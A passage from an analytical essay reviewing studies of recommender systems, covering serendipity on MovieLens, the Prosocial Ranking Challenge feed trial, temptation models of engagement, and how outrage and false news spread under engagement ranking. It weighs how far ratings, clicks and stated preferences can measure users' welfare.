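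Chen and colleagues also estimated how the ratings affect one another. In their model, satisfaction rises by about 0.40 SD for each SD of timeliness, 0.35 for relevance, 0.15 for novelty and 0.07 for unexpectedness, counting both direct and indirect effects. These figures are weaker evidence than the comparison of algorithms, because someone who likes a product may rate it highly on everything. The link between "pleasant surprise" and satisfaction is also nearly true by definition. In the algorithm comparison, serendipity clearly beat relevance and novelty only among people who scored high on a curiosity quiz.

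One kind of surprise seems to be particularly unwelcome. Kotkov, Konstan and colleagues, in *Investigating Serendipity in Recommender Systems Based on Real User Feedback*, surveyed 475 users of the film site MovieLens about 2,146 films they had recently rated. They distinguished four kinds of unexpected film:

- one the user hadn't expected to enjoy
- one the user wouldn't have found alone
- one unlike the user's usual films
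- one the user was surprised to see the site recommend

Only films that people hadn't expected to enjoy reliably lowered satisfaction. The odds of a more positive answer to "I am glad I watched this movie" were about 60% lower for these films than for others. The other three kinds had no clear effect on satisfaction. All four kinds, as well as novel films, made people more likely to say that a film had broadened their preferences.

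The study by Kotkov and colleagues probably understates how much a bad surprise harms users, because it included only films that users had given at least 3.5 stars out of 5. That leaves out every unexpected film that people hated. The study also asked users about their expectations after they had watched the films, and people who loved a film may wrongly remember having looked forward to it.

Some people don't want more novelty. Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, interviewed 17 active MovieLens users, most of whom had felt pigeonholed by the site at some point. Of the ten who expressed a clear attitude to this, six were neutral, since a narrow list can make choosing easier. The researchers then offered a larger group of users either a row of broader suggestions or a slider with five levels of diversity.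 How much control people had over their exploration and whether they liked the interface were better predictors of their satisfaction. People may welcome an unusual film more when they have just used the slider to ask for one.

Most of this fits the Wundt curve, the idea that people like a moderate amount of surprise. They respond well to things slightly outside their habits and badly to things unrelated to those habits. The evidence that they respond well to slight novelty is mostly engagement data, while the Taobao and MovieLens surveys show more directly that they respond badly to unrelated things.

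### Can satisfaction with an item stand in for welfare?

None of these researchers reported on participants' sleep, mood through the day or satisfaction with life. Their closest measures were questions about a product, a film or the recommender itself, and it is unclear whether the answers are a good guide to welfare.

There's a reasonable case for treating ratings as a measure of welfare, since people usually know whether they enjoyed a film, and enjoyment is part of a good life. Ratings can also distinguish a video someone loved from one they watched in irritation, which watch time can't do. Users would probably be better off if a platform tried to raise honest ratings rather than clicks.

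But the ratings of individual recommendations don't add up to the value of the whole recommender. Kotkov and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 21 people compared a serendipitous recommender with one built for accuracy. The participants rated the serendipitous recommendations lower, yet most preferred using that system. Perhaps a few excellent finds made up for many misses, or perhaps people liked the feeling of discovery. A company that maximised the average rating would have picked the recommender that most participants liked less.

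Item ratings also leave out what people would have done otherwise. Suppose viewers would have rated each of the 37 extra minutes a month in Li and Tuzhilin's experiment 6 out of 10. They gained if the videos replaced a dull wait for a bus that they'd have rated 3, but lost if the videos replaced sleep or a phone call with a friend that they'd have rated 8. The video ratings would be the same in both cases. This omission matters most for systems that increase viewing time, as several of these did.

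A survey taken the same evening can also greatly underestimate a film's benefit, because a film that someone finds only moderately enjoyable may introduce them to a director they love for the rest of their life. The broadened preferences in the MovieLens study are weak evidence of such gains, though a person can acquire wider tastes without becoming happier.

These experiments don't show whether recommenders built for novelty or curiosity harm or benefit people. To find out, someone would have to randomly assign people to more or less novel feeds for months and ask them about their lives as well as the videos they watch. Platforms could do this easily, since they already run both experiments and surveys.

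## A six-month trial of posts chosen to surprise or to interest both parties

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the browser-extension trial that Stray and colleagues ran around the 2024 US election, came close to such an experiment. One of its five rankings favoured political posts likely to surprise people, and another favoured posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats. The researchers asked participants about their wellbeing and experience of the platforms as well as their politics.

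Judges in a contest called the Prosocial Ranking Challenge picked eight finalists from 21 entries, and three of those rankings went into the trial. The researchers added two of their own. The contest's *Frequently Asked Questions* warned entrants that their changes mustn't make people want to leave the experiment, so the contest favoured rankings that participants would tolerate.

The control group of 2,729 people kept the ordinary feeds, and each ranking had between 1,312 and 1,444 people:

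- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, respect and reasoning. (Curiosity was on the list too, but it meant that the writer asked questions, not that the post made readers curious.)
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- **Add News** inserted posts from 95 reliable news outlets, matched to topics the person already saw.
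- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones.
- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that both parties would probably find interesting.

### How the software chose surprising posts

Challenging Stereotypes builds on research showing that Americans think the other party is more extreme and more uniform than it is. Its researchers hoped that posts contradicting this image would soften people's feelings toward that party.

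Their software regularly collected posts from 647 Facebook pages, X accounts and Reddit communities. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, rated whether each post was "ideologically surprising". The prompt included examples of surprising posts, such as a Democratic politician rejecting reparations for African-Americans or Texas producing more solar energy than California, and an unsurprising one, a Republican calling for lower taxes. Whenever a participant loaded the feed, the software replaced the most political fifth of the posts with surprising ones, alternating between liberal and conservative.

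A post could also qualify if the participant would probably disagree with it but usually agreed with its source, or the reverse. The software could look for such posts because the first survey had recorded each participant's views on nine issues. Posts that challenged stereotypes generally had priority.

Each post had the same stereotype rating for everyone, although a solar engineer in Texas would learn nothing from the post about solar energy. The mismatch score depended more on the individual participant, but it estimated disagreement rather than surprise. Nobody asked participants whether the posts had surprised them. The Taobao study is a reason not to assume that they did, since the most unexpected product there was the bestseller. Participants may also have got used to the posts, since they saw them every day.

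### How the software chose posts to interest both parties

Diverse Approval first identified "civic" posts, meaning posts about political or social issues. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored possible replacements from 1 to 5 on how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find them, and again for an average Democrat. A post needed at least a 3 for both. Among those that passed, the software favoured posts with a higher score for the less interested party, so a post with two 4s had an advantage over one with a 5 and a 3.

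The software replaced every civic post in the feed with one that had passed, and added more if civic posts made up less than 15% of the feed. The replacements came from news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress, along with the sources that Challenging Stereotypes used.

This is the closest the trial came to ranking by interestingness, but it isn't very close, because the scores were for an imaginary average partisan rather than for the person reading. The score also mixed interest with value, so a worthy but dull post could pass. The researchers didn't systematically check the model's scores.

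### What changed across the five rankings

As planned, the researchers combined all five rankings and compared them with the ordinary feeds. The combined rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD. Their index included the feeling thermometer and questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. The thermometer gap averaged about 40 degrees and shrank by about 1.5, which just missed significance at the 5% level. That drop is similar to the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found in an earlier experiment on X. Trust in people generally also rose, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not change significantly.

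People's experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. For each platform, the researchers asked whether in the past two weeks people had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful or important, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world. They combined the answers into one score and published only that. The abstract describes the change as more negative experiences, but the score could also have fallen because people had fewer good ones.

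The evidence for worse experience is stronger than the evidence for lower polarization. The researchers report eight survey outcomes, and if nothing had changed, eight independent tests would still have about a one-in-three chance of producing at least one significant result. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Dependent Variables* includes a plan to correct for this, but the published results include no correction. If we apply a simple one by dividing the 5% threshold by eight, the change in experience is still significant but the change in polarization isn't. This test is strict, and four of the five rankings aimed to reduce polarization, so I wouldn't dismiss the polarization result, though it is fragile.

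Wellbeing didn't detectably change. The estimate was −0.003 SD, and the data are compatible with effects from about −0.04 to +0.03. The trial used the World Health Organization's five-item index, on which people rate how often they have felt cheerful, calm, active and rested, and how often "my daily life has been filled with things that interest me". The last item would be particularly useful here, but the researchers again published only the combined score.

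They also tried to measure mood closer to the moment by asking people, in the feed, whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. They found no effect, but with only 2,297 answers, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large one.

The results for time are harder to interpret. Stray and colleagues report that people spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. These figures are supposed to cover all five rankings, but they match the separate figures for the two Uprank Bridging rankings almost to the third decimal place, so they are probably a poor guide to the other three.

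The cognitive scientist Tom Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, suggests that X's usual feed had become so infuriating that the alternatives were a respite. That's possible, but Diverse Approval doesn't fit this explanation. Posts that both parties value should have been the most likely to be a respite, yet Diverse Approval's users spent half a minute less on X each day, a drop of about a sixth.

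### Surprise raised engagement and worsened experience

The results for each ranking are more informative about surprise. In this table, an asterisk marks a difference significant at the 5% level. Actions include likes and shares, and both actions and minutes are totals for the three platforms.

| | Polarization (SD) | Experience (SD) | Wellbeing (SD) | Minutes per day | Actions per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
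| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.013 | +0.06 | +0.64* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.013 | −0.30* | −0.55* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.016 | −0.03 | −0.08 |
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.006 | −0.26 | +0.05 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.003 | −0.06 | +0.19 |

People who got the surprising posts took about 11% more actions but reported a slightly worse experience. The drop would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 47th percentile. It is unlikely to be due to chance, since it would remain significant after a correction for all forty combinations of ranking and survey outcome.

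Users of Diverse Approval, by contrast, took about 9% fewer actions and spent less time on the platforms, but didn't report a detectably worse experience. A platform that judged the rankings by engagement alone would therefore have favoured the one people liked less. It's a little odd that posts chosen partly for being "engaging" reduced engagement. Perhaps a post that both parties find moderately interesting is less gripping than one a platform picks for a particular person.

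We can't tell whether the extra actions under Challenging Stereotypes were approving or hostile. The published count doesn't separate the two, and the team hadn't analysed the text of the posts when it announced the results.

### Was surprise the cause?

Stray and colleagues don't know why experience got worse. They suggest that people may dislike reading things that contradict their preconceptions, that negative news may upset them, or that the software may have removed posts they valued from accounts they followed. The team adds in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that it never really tested the rankings on users beforehand.

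Diverse Approval also removed political posts and inserted posts from accounts people didn't follow, but experience hardly changed, so replacement probably isn't enough to explain why experience fell with Challenging Stereotypes. Add News removed nothing and didn't aim for surprise, yet experience fell by about as much. Many of the surprising posts came from news organisations such as The Hill, Fox News and Politico, so perhaps people were just reacting to more news in the middle of a bitter election.

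Comparing Challenging Stereotypes with Diverse Approval best isolates the effect of surprise, because both rankings replaced political posts on the same feeds from almost the same dates. Experience was 0.054 SD worse under Challenging Stereotypes, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. This is some evidence that choosing posts for surprise made the feed worse, but the two rankings also replaced different shares of the feed and drew on partly different sources.

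A software fault also complicates the comparison. Around 12 January, the system that rated new posts for Challenging Stereotypes stopped working, and participants then got posts more than three days old. The final survey ran from 10 to 20 January, so some complaints may have been about stale news.

Challenging Stereotypes only showed posts that had passed filters against outrage bait, conspiracy theories, pessimism, strong partisanship and frivolity, so it didn't test surprise alone. A ranking without those filters might show people more falsehoods and insults, which can also be surprising, and more jokes. I'd guess that the filters made the experience better overall, in which case showing people surprising political posts without filters would be worse than the trial suggests.

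The result also may not extend beyond politics. Among the MovieLens users, the only kind of unexpected film that reliably lowered satisfaction was one people hadn't expected to enjoy. People often don't expect to enjoy a post that contradicts their political views, but they may expect to enjoy an unfamiliar song or recipe.

### What the trial could have missed

Neither Challenging Stereotypes nor Diverse Approval significantly reduced polarization, but either may still have had an effect. The plausible range for Challenging Stereotypes runs from a fall of about 0.06 SD to a rise of about 0.02 SD, which easily includes the fall that Add News produced. If the true effect were a fall of 0.02 SD, a trial this precise would detect it less than one time in five. The team acknowledges that it can't tell which ranking reduced polarization most.

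There is slight evidence that the surprising posts didn't correct people's picture of the other party. Participants' estimates of the other side's support for political violence rose by 0.072 SD, whereas the theory behind the ranking would predict a fall. The increase just missed statistical significance, and with forty results in the table, some near misses are to be expected.

The lack of an effect on wellbeing is also weak evidence, because people saw so few of the chosen posts. About half of the participants said that they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day, but the extension recorded an average of about 8.4 minutes a day on desktop computers. If a fifth of that time went to surprising posts, people spent less than two minutes a day on them, which is very unlikely to change how cheerful or rested anyone felt. The two rankings also started in October, later than planned,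 so people had used them for only about three months by the final survey.

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the trial's public registration, allowed for up to 12,000 answers to the final survey, about three times as many as the researchers received. Dropout is less worrying than this shortfall suggests, because surprising posts don't appear to have driven people away. The response rate to the later surveys was about 2 percentage points higher in the group shown those posts than in the control group, a difference within the range of chance.

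Participants also could not choose how much surprise they got, and control over exploration was important to the MovieLens users. Stray has since helped to build MySky, a feed on the social network Bluesky that offers some control. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) reports that MySky has more than 60,000 daily users, who can set how much weight it gives to "engaging" and "constructive" posts.

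Stray and colleagues expect that polarization would fall further if a platform adopted such rankings for everyone, partly because journalists and politicians would start to write what the ranking rewards. That incentive could easily backfire if the ranking rewards surprise. Writers who learned that a language model ranked posts by ideological surprise could begin every post with "As a lifelong Republican" or "As a lifelong Democrat", whether or not it was true, and readers would soon learn to ignore these claims.

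## Engagement compared with what users say they want

In the trial around the 2024 election, people who got surprising posts were more active on their feeds but reported a slightly worse experience. This result is hard to explain if people's behaviour shows what they want, as platforms assume when they rank by engagement.

### A user with two sets of preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them, so the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl. Refilling a bowl of salad would have been fine, but the guest may have been hoping that someone would take the chips away.

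In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. When an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. When it doesn't, the reflective side decides whether to stay. The reflective side also decides whether to open the app, allowing for how long the impulsive side is likely to keep the user there. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the user's real ones, so they define welfare by those preferences.

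A session depends on four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item while the reflective side is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user would otherwise have done with the time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness".

On average, this gives:

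items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

welfare = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with *q* covers the items the user wanted, and the part with *p* covers the items the user viewed anyway. Suppose q = 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. If v = 2.5 and W = 0.5, each of the ten is worth 2 more than the alternative, for a total of +20. Each item after that leaves the user 0.5 worse off, because it takes time and has no value. The table shows what happens as the platform's items become more tempting but no better.

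| Chance that an item pulls the user on (*p*) | Items wanted | Extra items | Total viewed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | +20 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | +19.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 19 | +15.5 |
| 0.976 | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.98 | – | – | 0 | 0 (the user stays away, since a visit would be worth −4.5) |

By the time the user is viewing 50 items, use has risen fivefold and the visit has no net value to the user. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only temptation varies, use always peaks exactly where welfare reaches zero. Past that point, the user goes "cold turkey" and stops visiting, so from the platform's side, use climbs steadily and then drops to nothing.

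The platform in this model wants users to be happy, but it observes only how long they stay, and better content lengthens sessions too. If *q* rose to 0.98 and no item were tempting, the user would also view 50 items but would gain 100 from them. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these two users it has.

Temptation isn't always bad either. Suppose more tempting items are also somewhat better, so that *v* rises from 2.5 to 3.5 as *p* rises from 0 to 1. Welfare then peaks at about +26, when the user views 13 or 14 items. But if the platform kept making items more tempting until use peaked, the user would view about 70 items and welfare would be zero again.

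Curiosity could lengthen a session in two ways. People may keep watching one series mostly because each episode ends on a cliffhanger, and another, about astronomy, because they continue to value it. A recommender that learns from completed views would count both as successes.

The model may understate the harm because it assumes users foresee how a visit will go, so on average they are never worse off than if they had stayed away. Real people may misjudge this, which is one reason to run deactivation studies. The model also leaves out addiction, in which past use changes how much a person gets from future use.

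### What the user would otherwise do

In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, the alternative to scrolling always has the same value. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, let it vary, and this can reverse the verdict on a tempting feed. They call an item's real value to the user "enrichment" and assume that people choose whichever option has the highest score on this formula:

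choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and is low for impulsive people. The options include anything the person could do away from the platform. One of the three researchers ordered the nearly four-hour *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix's DVD service, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight.

The next table adapts their examples, with invented numbers and λ = 0.25. One person's alternative is online gambling (enrichment −5, choice score 4.75), and another's is studying for an exam (enrichment 10, choice score 4).

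| Video the platform recommends | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Result for the gambler | Result for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lecture | 8 | 2 | 3.5 | Gambles (−5) | Studies (+10) |
| Popular science | 5 | 7 | 6.5 | Watches (+5) | Watches (+5) |
| Cats | 2 | 9 | 7.25 | Watches (+2) | Watches (+2) |

A platform that always recommended the most enriching video would show both the student and the gambler the lecture, which suits the student but sends the gambler back to the casino. Ranking by clicks would show them both cat videos, which helps the gambler but takes up the evening the student would have spent revising. Anwar and colleagues prove that the best rule in their model takes into account what each person will do if the recommendation doesn't appeal to them. This rule recommends popular science to the gambler and the lecture to the student.

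The same pattern appeared in simulations with 1,000 artificial users. When users' alternatives were worse than the platform, ranking by clicks left them better off than ranking by enrichment. So an engagement feed may well be good for someone who would otherwise do something worse, and a company that wants to know whether its feed benefits people has to find out what they would do without it.

To apply the rule, a platform would also have to separate enrichment from temptation. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it, so an item that many people choose and then rate poorly is probably tempting. They tested this only in simulations. One used real film ratings from MovieLens, but they had to invent the records of which films people had passed over. Since the artificial users behaved as the model assumes, the results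 show that the method works if the model is right. The method suits YouTube and Netflix better than X, where people take in a post almost as soon as they see it.

### What Twitter's ranking chose

The audit by Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement feed with a chronological one and shows how far engagement and stated preference diverged. An earlier version of the paper reported that 52% of political tweets in the chronological feed expressed anger and 38% expressed hostility towards the tweet author's political opponents, compared with 62% and 46% in the engagement feed. The ranking therefore made political content angrier, but about half of the political tweets were angry even in the chronological feed.

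The researchers had expected the engagement ranking to make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because a platform wants people to come back. Readers did feel happier, by 0.12 SD, but they also felt sadder, more anxious and angrier. Anger rose by 0.27 SD across all tweets and 0.37 SD across political ones. Tweets from the engagement feed also made readers feel 0.17 SD worse about the other political party. These reactions may fade within the hour.

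Overall, people said they wanted the tweets in Twitter's engagement feed slightly more than those in the chronological one (by 0.06 SD). They wanted its political tweets less than the chronological feed's, by 0.18 SD. Yet the ranking clearly affected how long people stayed.

Milli and colleagues simulated a feed ranked by stated preference by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty they had rated. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier.

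But this feed was also closer to an echo chamber, in which people mostly see views they already hold. It was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. The engagement feed was less of an echo chamber than the chronological feed, with 16% of its political tweets coming from the reader's opponents, compared with 11%. The new feed also had less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the other side. People apparently objected more to insults aimed at their own side than to insults aimed at their opponents.

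This cost may be avoidable. When asked whether they wanted more tweets like the ones shown, people could answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", so many tweets tied. When the researchers broke these ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed had far less hostility and didn't shift towards the reader's own side. The study had only twenty tweets to choose from, half of which an engagement ranking had already picked. A platform would have thousands, and might find civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read.

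### Users' values and their replies

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let participants configure a feed around values they chose, instead of asking them about individual tweets. The order of posts in these feeds was not correlated with their order in the engagement feed. A post's place in the engagement feed was therefore no guide to how well it matched the person's values, which is a weaker result than finding that the engagement feed favored posts that conflicted with those values.

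In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found a conflict between the algorithm and users' values. In September and October 2024, they surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and concern for nature. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts. For each person, they compared the posts available from followed accounts with those X promoted to the For You page.

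They measured agreement with a rank correlation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the values posts expressed most were the ones the person held most strongly, in the same order. A correlation of −1 would mean the order was reversed, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Agreement with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| All posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 | 0.30 |
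| What X promoted from those posts | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that broadly shared their values, but X tended to promote the posts that fitted those values least. It most favoured posts that expressed rule conformity, societal security and tradition, and it demoted posts that expressed caring and dependability. Democrats' feeds were clearly further from their values than Republicans' feeds were from theirs. In a second study, the figure for Democrats was similar (−0.20), but the figure for Republicans was slightly positive (0.04), so X's ranking may not conflict with Republicans' values.

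Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost things they agree with, but they also reply to things they object to. If a Democrat argues with a post, X predicts more such replies. Because it weights replies heavily, it then shows them more posts to argue with, much as a higher weight lifted the car-ban claim above the restored bicycle.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers had value labels for only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, or about 65. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the mechanism causally. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) goes further, claiming that the feed drifts away from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. The study can't show this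 because it didn't follow the same feeds over time.

How well a feed matches a person's values is also an imperfect measure of their welfare. A nurse who values caring above everything else may be happy with a feed full of football. A feed that matched people's values exactly might do little more than echo their tastes, a risk Epstein raises about a browser extension the team built to re-rank posts by users' values.

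### Toxic posts and curiosity

None of these studies measured curiosity, but *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether something can make people curious and leave them worse off.

The first study was a field experiment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube in 2022. The 742 participants, mostly recruited through Twitter advertisements, installed a browser extension. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what they did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic posts and comments from a random group of them, without notice. It hid any text that software predicted at least three in ten people would call toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. This removed about 7% of what the group would otherwise have seen.

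People who had toxic posts hidden from them spent less time on Facebook (down 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%) and YouTube (down 0.6 minutes, or 7%), with no clear change on Twitter. Much of the lost time went to other social media such as Reddit. Their own posts were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite related findings by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram and by Kalra on a TikTok-like app in India, where ranking algorithms increased both engagement and exposure to uncivil content.

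People opened the comments under posts 24% less often on Facebook and 13% less often on Twitter, but there was little sign that they liked, posted or reposted less. Toxic posts seem to make people want to look, even when they don't want to be seen approving.

The field experiment didn't measure welfare, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people. They randomly showed some participants more toxic posts than others and recorded who clicked to see the comments. Clicking took time and earned participants nothing. People who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click, an increase of 18% relative to the average.

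To measure welfare, the researchers asked people how much pay they would want for a later task that involved reading similar posts, since someone who expects to dislike the posts should ask for more. There was some evidence that people wanted more to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, and they also found the hateful post less entertaining. When a post contained swearing but no hatred, people wanted about the same amount as for a milder version, and they found it more entertaining.

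This is the most direct evidence that curiosity and welfare can diverge, but it has two weaknesses. First, the researchers inferred curiosity from clicks. Curiosity is a good explanation for clicks that reveal hidden comments and earn nothing, but some people may have clicked because they wanted to see the writer get told off. Second, the evidence that hateful posts caused harm was only suggestive. In the abstract of the May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues kept the finding about curiosity but dropped the statement that engagement and welfare can diverge.

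If the harm is real, some companies have a reason to cause it. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski (2024), in *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, show that a platform funded by advertising can profit from content that harms users, provided the content makes them stay longer. A platform funded by subscriptions generally can't, because people would pay less for it. (The exception is when people subscribe mainly because everyone else does.)

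### The case for trusting behaviour

Many economists trust what people do over what they say, and they could instead read the toxicity experiment as evidence that the extension made Facebook worse for users. When it hid toxic posts, people spent less time on Facebook and more on Reddit, perhaps partly because they had enjoyed the swearing it hid.

Survey answers also have faults. People may name the posts they think they ought to want, or answer with more than their own welfare in mind. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, participants distinguished what draws engagement from what an ideal feed should prioritise, but their choices partly reflected concerns about what other people should see. They also judged the balance of the whole feed, such as trustworthiness against relevance, which a question about a single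 post can't measure.

These are good reasons not to treat stated preference as the truth about welfare, but they don't explain the findings on hateful posts. People were more inclined to click on these posts, but in the same survey they seemed to want more money to read similar ones again. It's hard to see why someone would ask for extra pay just to sound respectable. People also don't seem to know their feeds very well. Participants in Epstein and colleagues' study thought X slightly favoured their values, when on average it did the opposite.

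Whether people keep coming back is probably a better guide to what they want than what they click on, because they have time to reconsider. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop at which 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using survey answers in a ranking can improve retention. If so, people's behaviour over months matches their stated preferences better than their behaviour over minutes does. But retention is still a weak test of welfare. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users come back whether they would gain 20 from each visit or almost nothing.

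## Outrage and false news under rankings that reward attention

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking chose angrier tweets than a chronological feed did, but they couldn't take the ranking apart to see why. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, got around this by building their own rankings on Bluesky, which lets outsiders supply feeds. They recruited 2,000 American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each person used one of three feeds, assigned at random:

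- an engagement feed, which took the most popular posts on Bluesky from the past day or week and chose those most similar to posts the user had liked
- a chronological feed, apparently drawn from Bluesky as a whole and not only from accounts the user followed
- a redesigned feed, which also started from popular posts but moved political posts down if they were toxic or came from "super-posters" (accounts with more than five posts that day), and moved them up if they made reasoned points

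Moral outrage and political content were about 37% more common in the engagement feed than in the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more common after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election increase for political posts at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% is probably for outrage. About a quarter of all Bluesky posts were political, and a 57.3% increase from that level would bring the share to roughly two in five.

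### Whose attention the feed rewarded

Kellogg Insight reports that hardly any participants interacted with toxic or outraged posts, and that a small group of very active accounts produced and promoted most of this material. Posts from strangers, which the ranking selected because they were popular across the platform, were also more often toxic than posts from accounts people followed (15.8% versus 10.0% at the peak). So an engagement feed may show someone an angry post because other people engaged with it, even if that person has never shown any interest in such posts.

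The engagement feed didn't significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. In some of the secondary analyses by Brady and colleagues, people with this feed interacted slightly less with toxic posts than people with the chronological feed, even though they saw more of them. The number of logins didn't differ, but this is weak evidence about whether people wanted to come back, because the study's instructions required everyone to log in twice a day and interact with posts at least three times a week.

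The feed did change what people believed about others. Compared with the chronological group, those who used it thought their own party disliked the other side more, particularly after the election. They also underestimated how acceptable other users found toxic political posts, with estimates about 5 points lower than the chronological group's on a scale from −50 to 50. (A quotation in Northwestern's announcement mistakenly reverses this finding.) William Brady, who led the study, suggests that toxic posts often start fights, and that readers take the fights as a sign of disapproval.

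Before the election, people with the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic content on Bluesky by around 30 percentage points. People with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts, but their estimates were almost 4 points lower.

After the election, people with the redesigned feed enjoyed Bluesky more than people with the engagement feed. They rated statements such as "My overall experience on BlueSky is positive and fulfilling", so the result concerns satisfaction with the app, not with life in general. The researchers had also listed enjoyment as an exploratory outcome, so the result is more tentative than one they had set out to test.

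It isn't clear which part of the redesign helped. Kellogg Insight presents the fall in toxic posts as a side effect of demoting super-posters, but the ranking formula also penalised toxic political posts directly. The bonus for reasoned posts seems to have achieved little, since the redesigned feed contained slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed. Super-posters write many reasoned posts and many toxic ones, so demoting these accounts removed some of both. About a tenth of the posts that software labelled as constructive also expressed outrage, and the engagement ranking favoured those.

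### How false news spread on Twitter

The Bluesky study didn't measure novelty, and outrage often isn't novel. The best-known evidence that novelty helps harmful content spread comes from research on false news. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) traced about 126,000 chains of retweets from 2006 to 2017, each of which began with a claim that fact-checkers had judged true, false or mixed.

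False claims travelled further and faster than true ones. The largest 1% of retweet chains of false claims routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000 people, while chains of true claims rarely got beyond 1,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. The accounts that spread false claims had fewer followers, so the size of their audience can't explain the difference. After adjustment for such differences between accounts, false claims were 70% more likely to be retweeted. Automated accounts sped up true and false claims about equally.

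Twitter introduced its engagement-ranked timeline in 2016, so for most of this period people saw tweets in roughly chronological order. The study is therefore mainly evidence about what people share. A ranking that rewards retweets would presumably increase the advantage false claims already had.

To measure novelty, Vosoughi and colleagues took about 5,000 people who had retweeted rumours and sampled some 25,000 tweets from their feeds in the 60 days before the retweet. Software described each tweet as a mixture of 200 topics, and a rumour counted as novel if its mixture differed from that of the earlier tweets. One of the three measures of difference uses the formula for Bayesian surprise, with a topic's share in the rumour as the new belief and its share in the earlier tweets as the old one.

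Suppose someone's recent feed was 60% politics, 39% sport and 1% sharks. A tweet entirely about sharks scores 6.6 bits, and one entirely about politics scores 0.7. But the political tweet scores 0.7 whether it reports a routine vote or falsely announces that the president has resigned. The measure detects unfamiliar subjects, so it can miss a startling claim about a familiar one.

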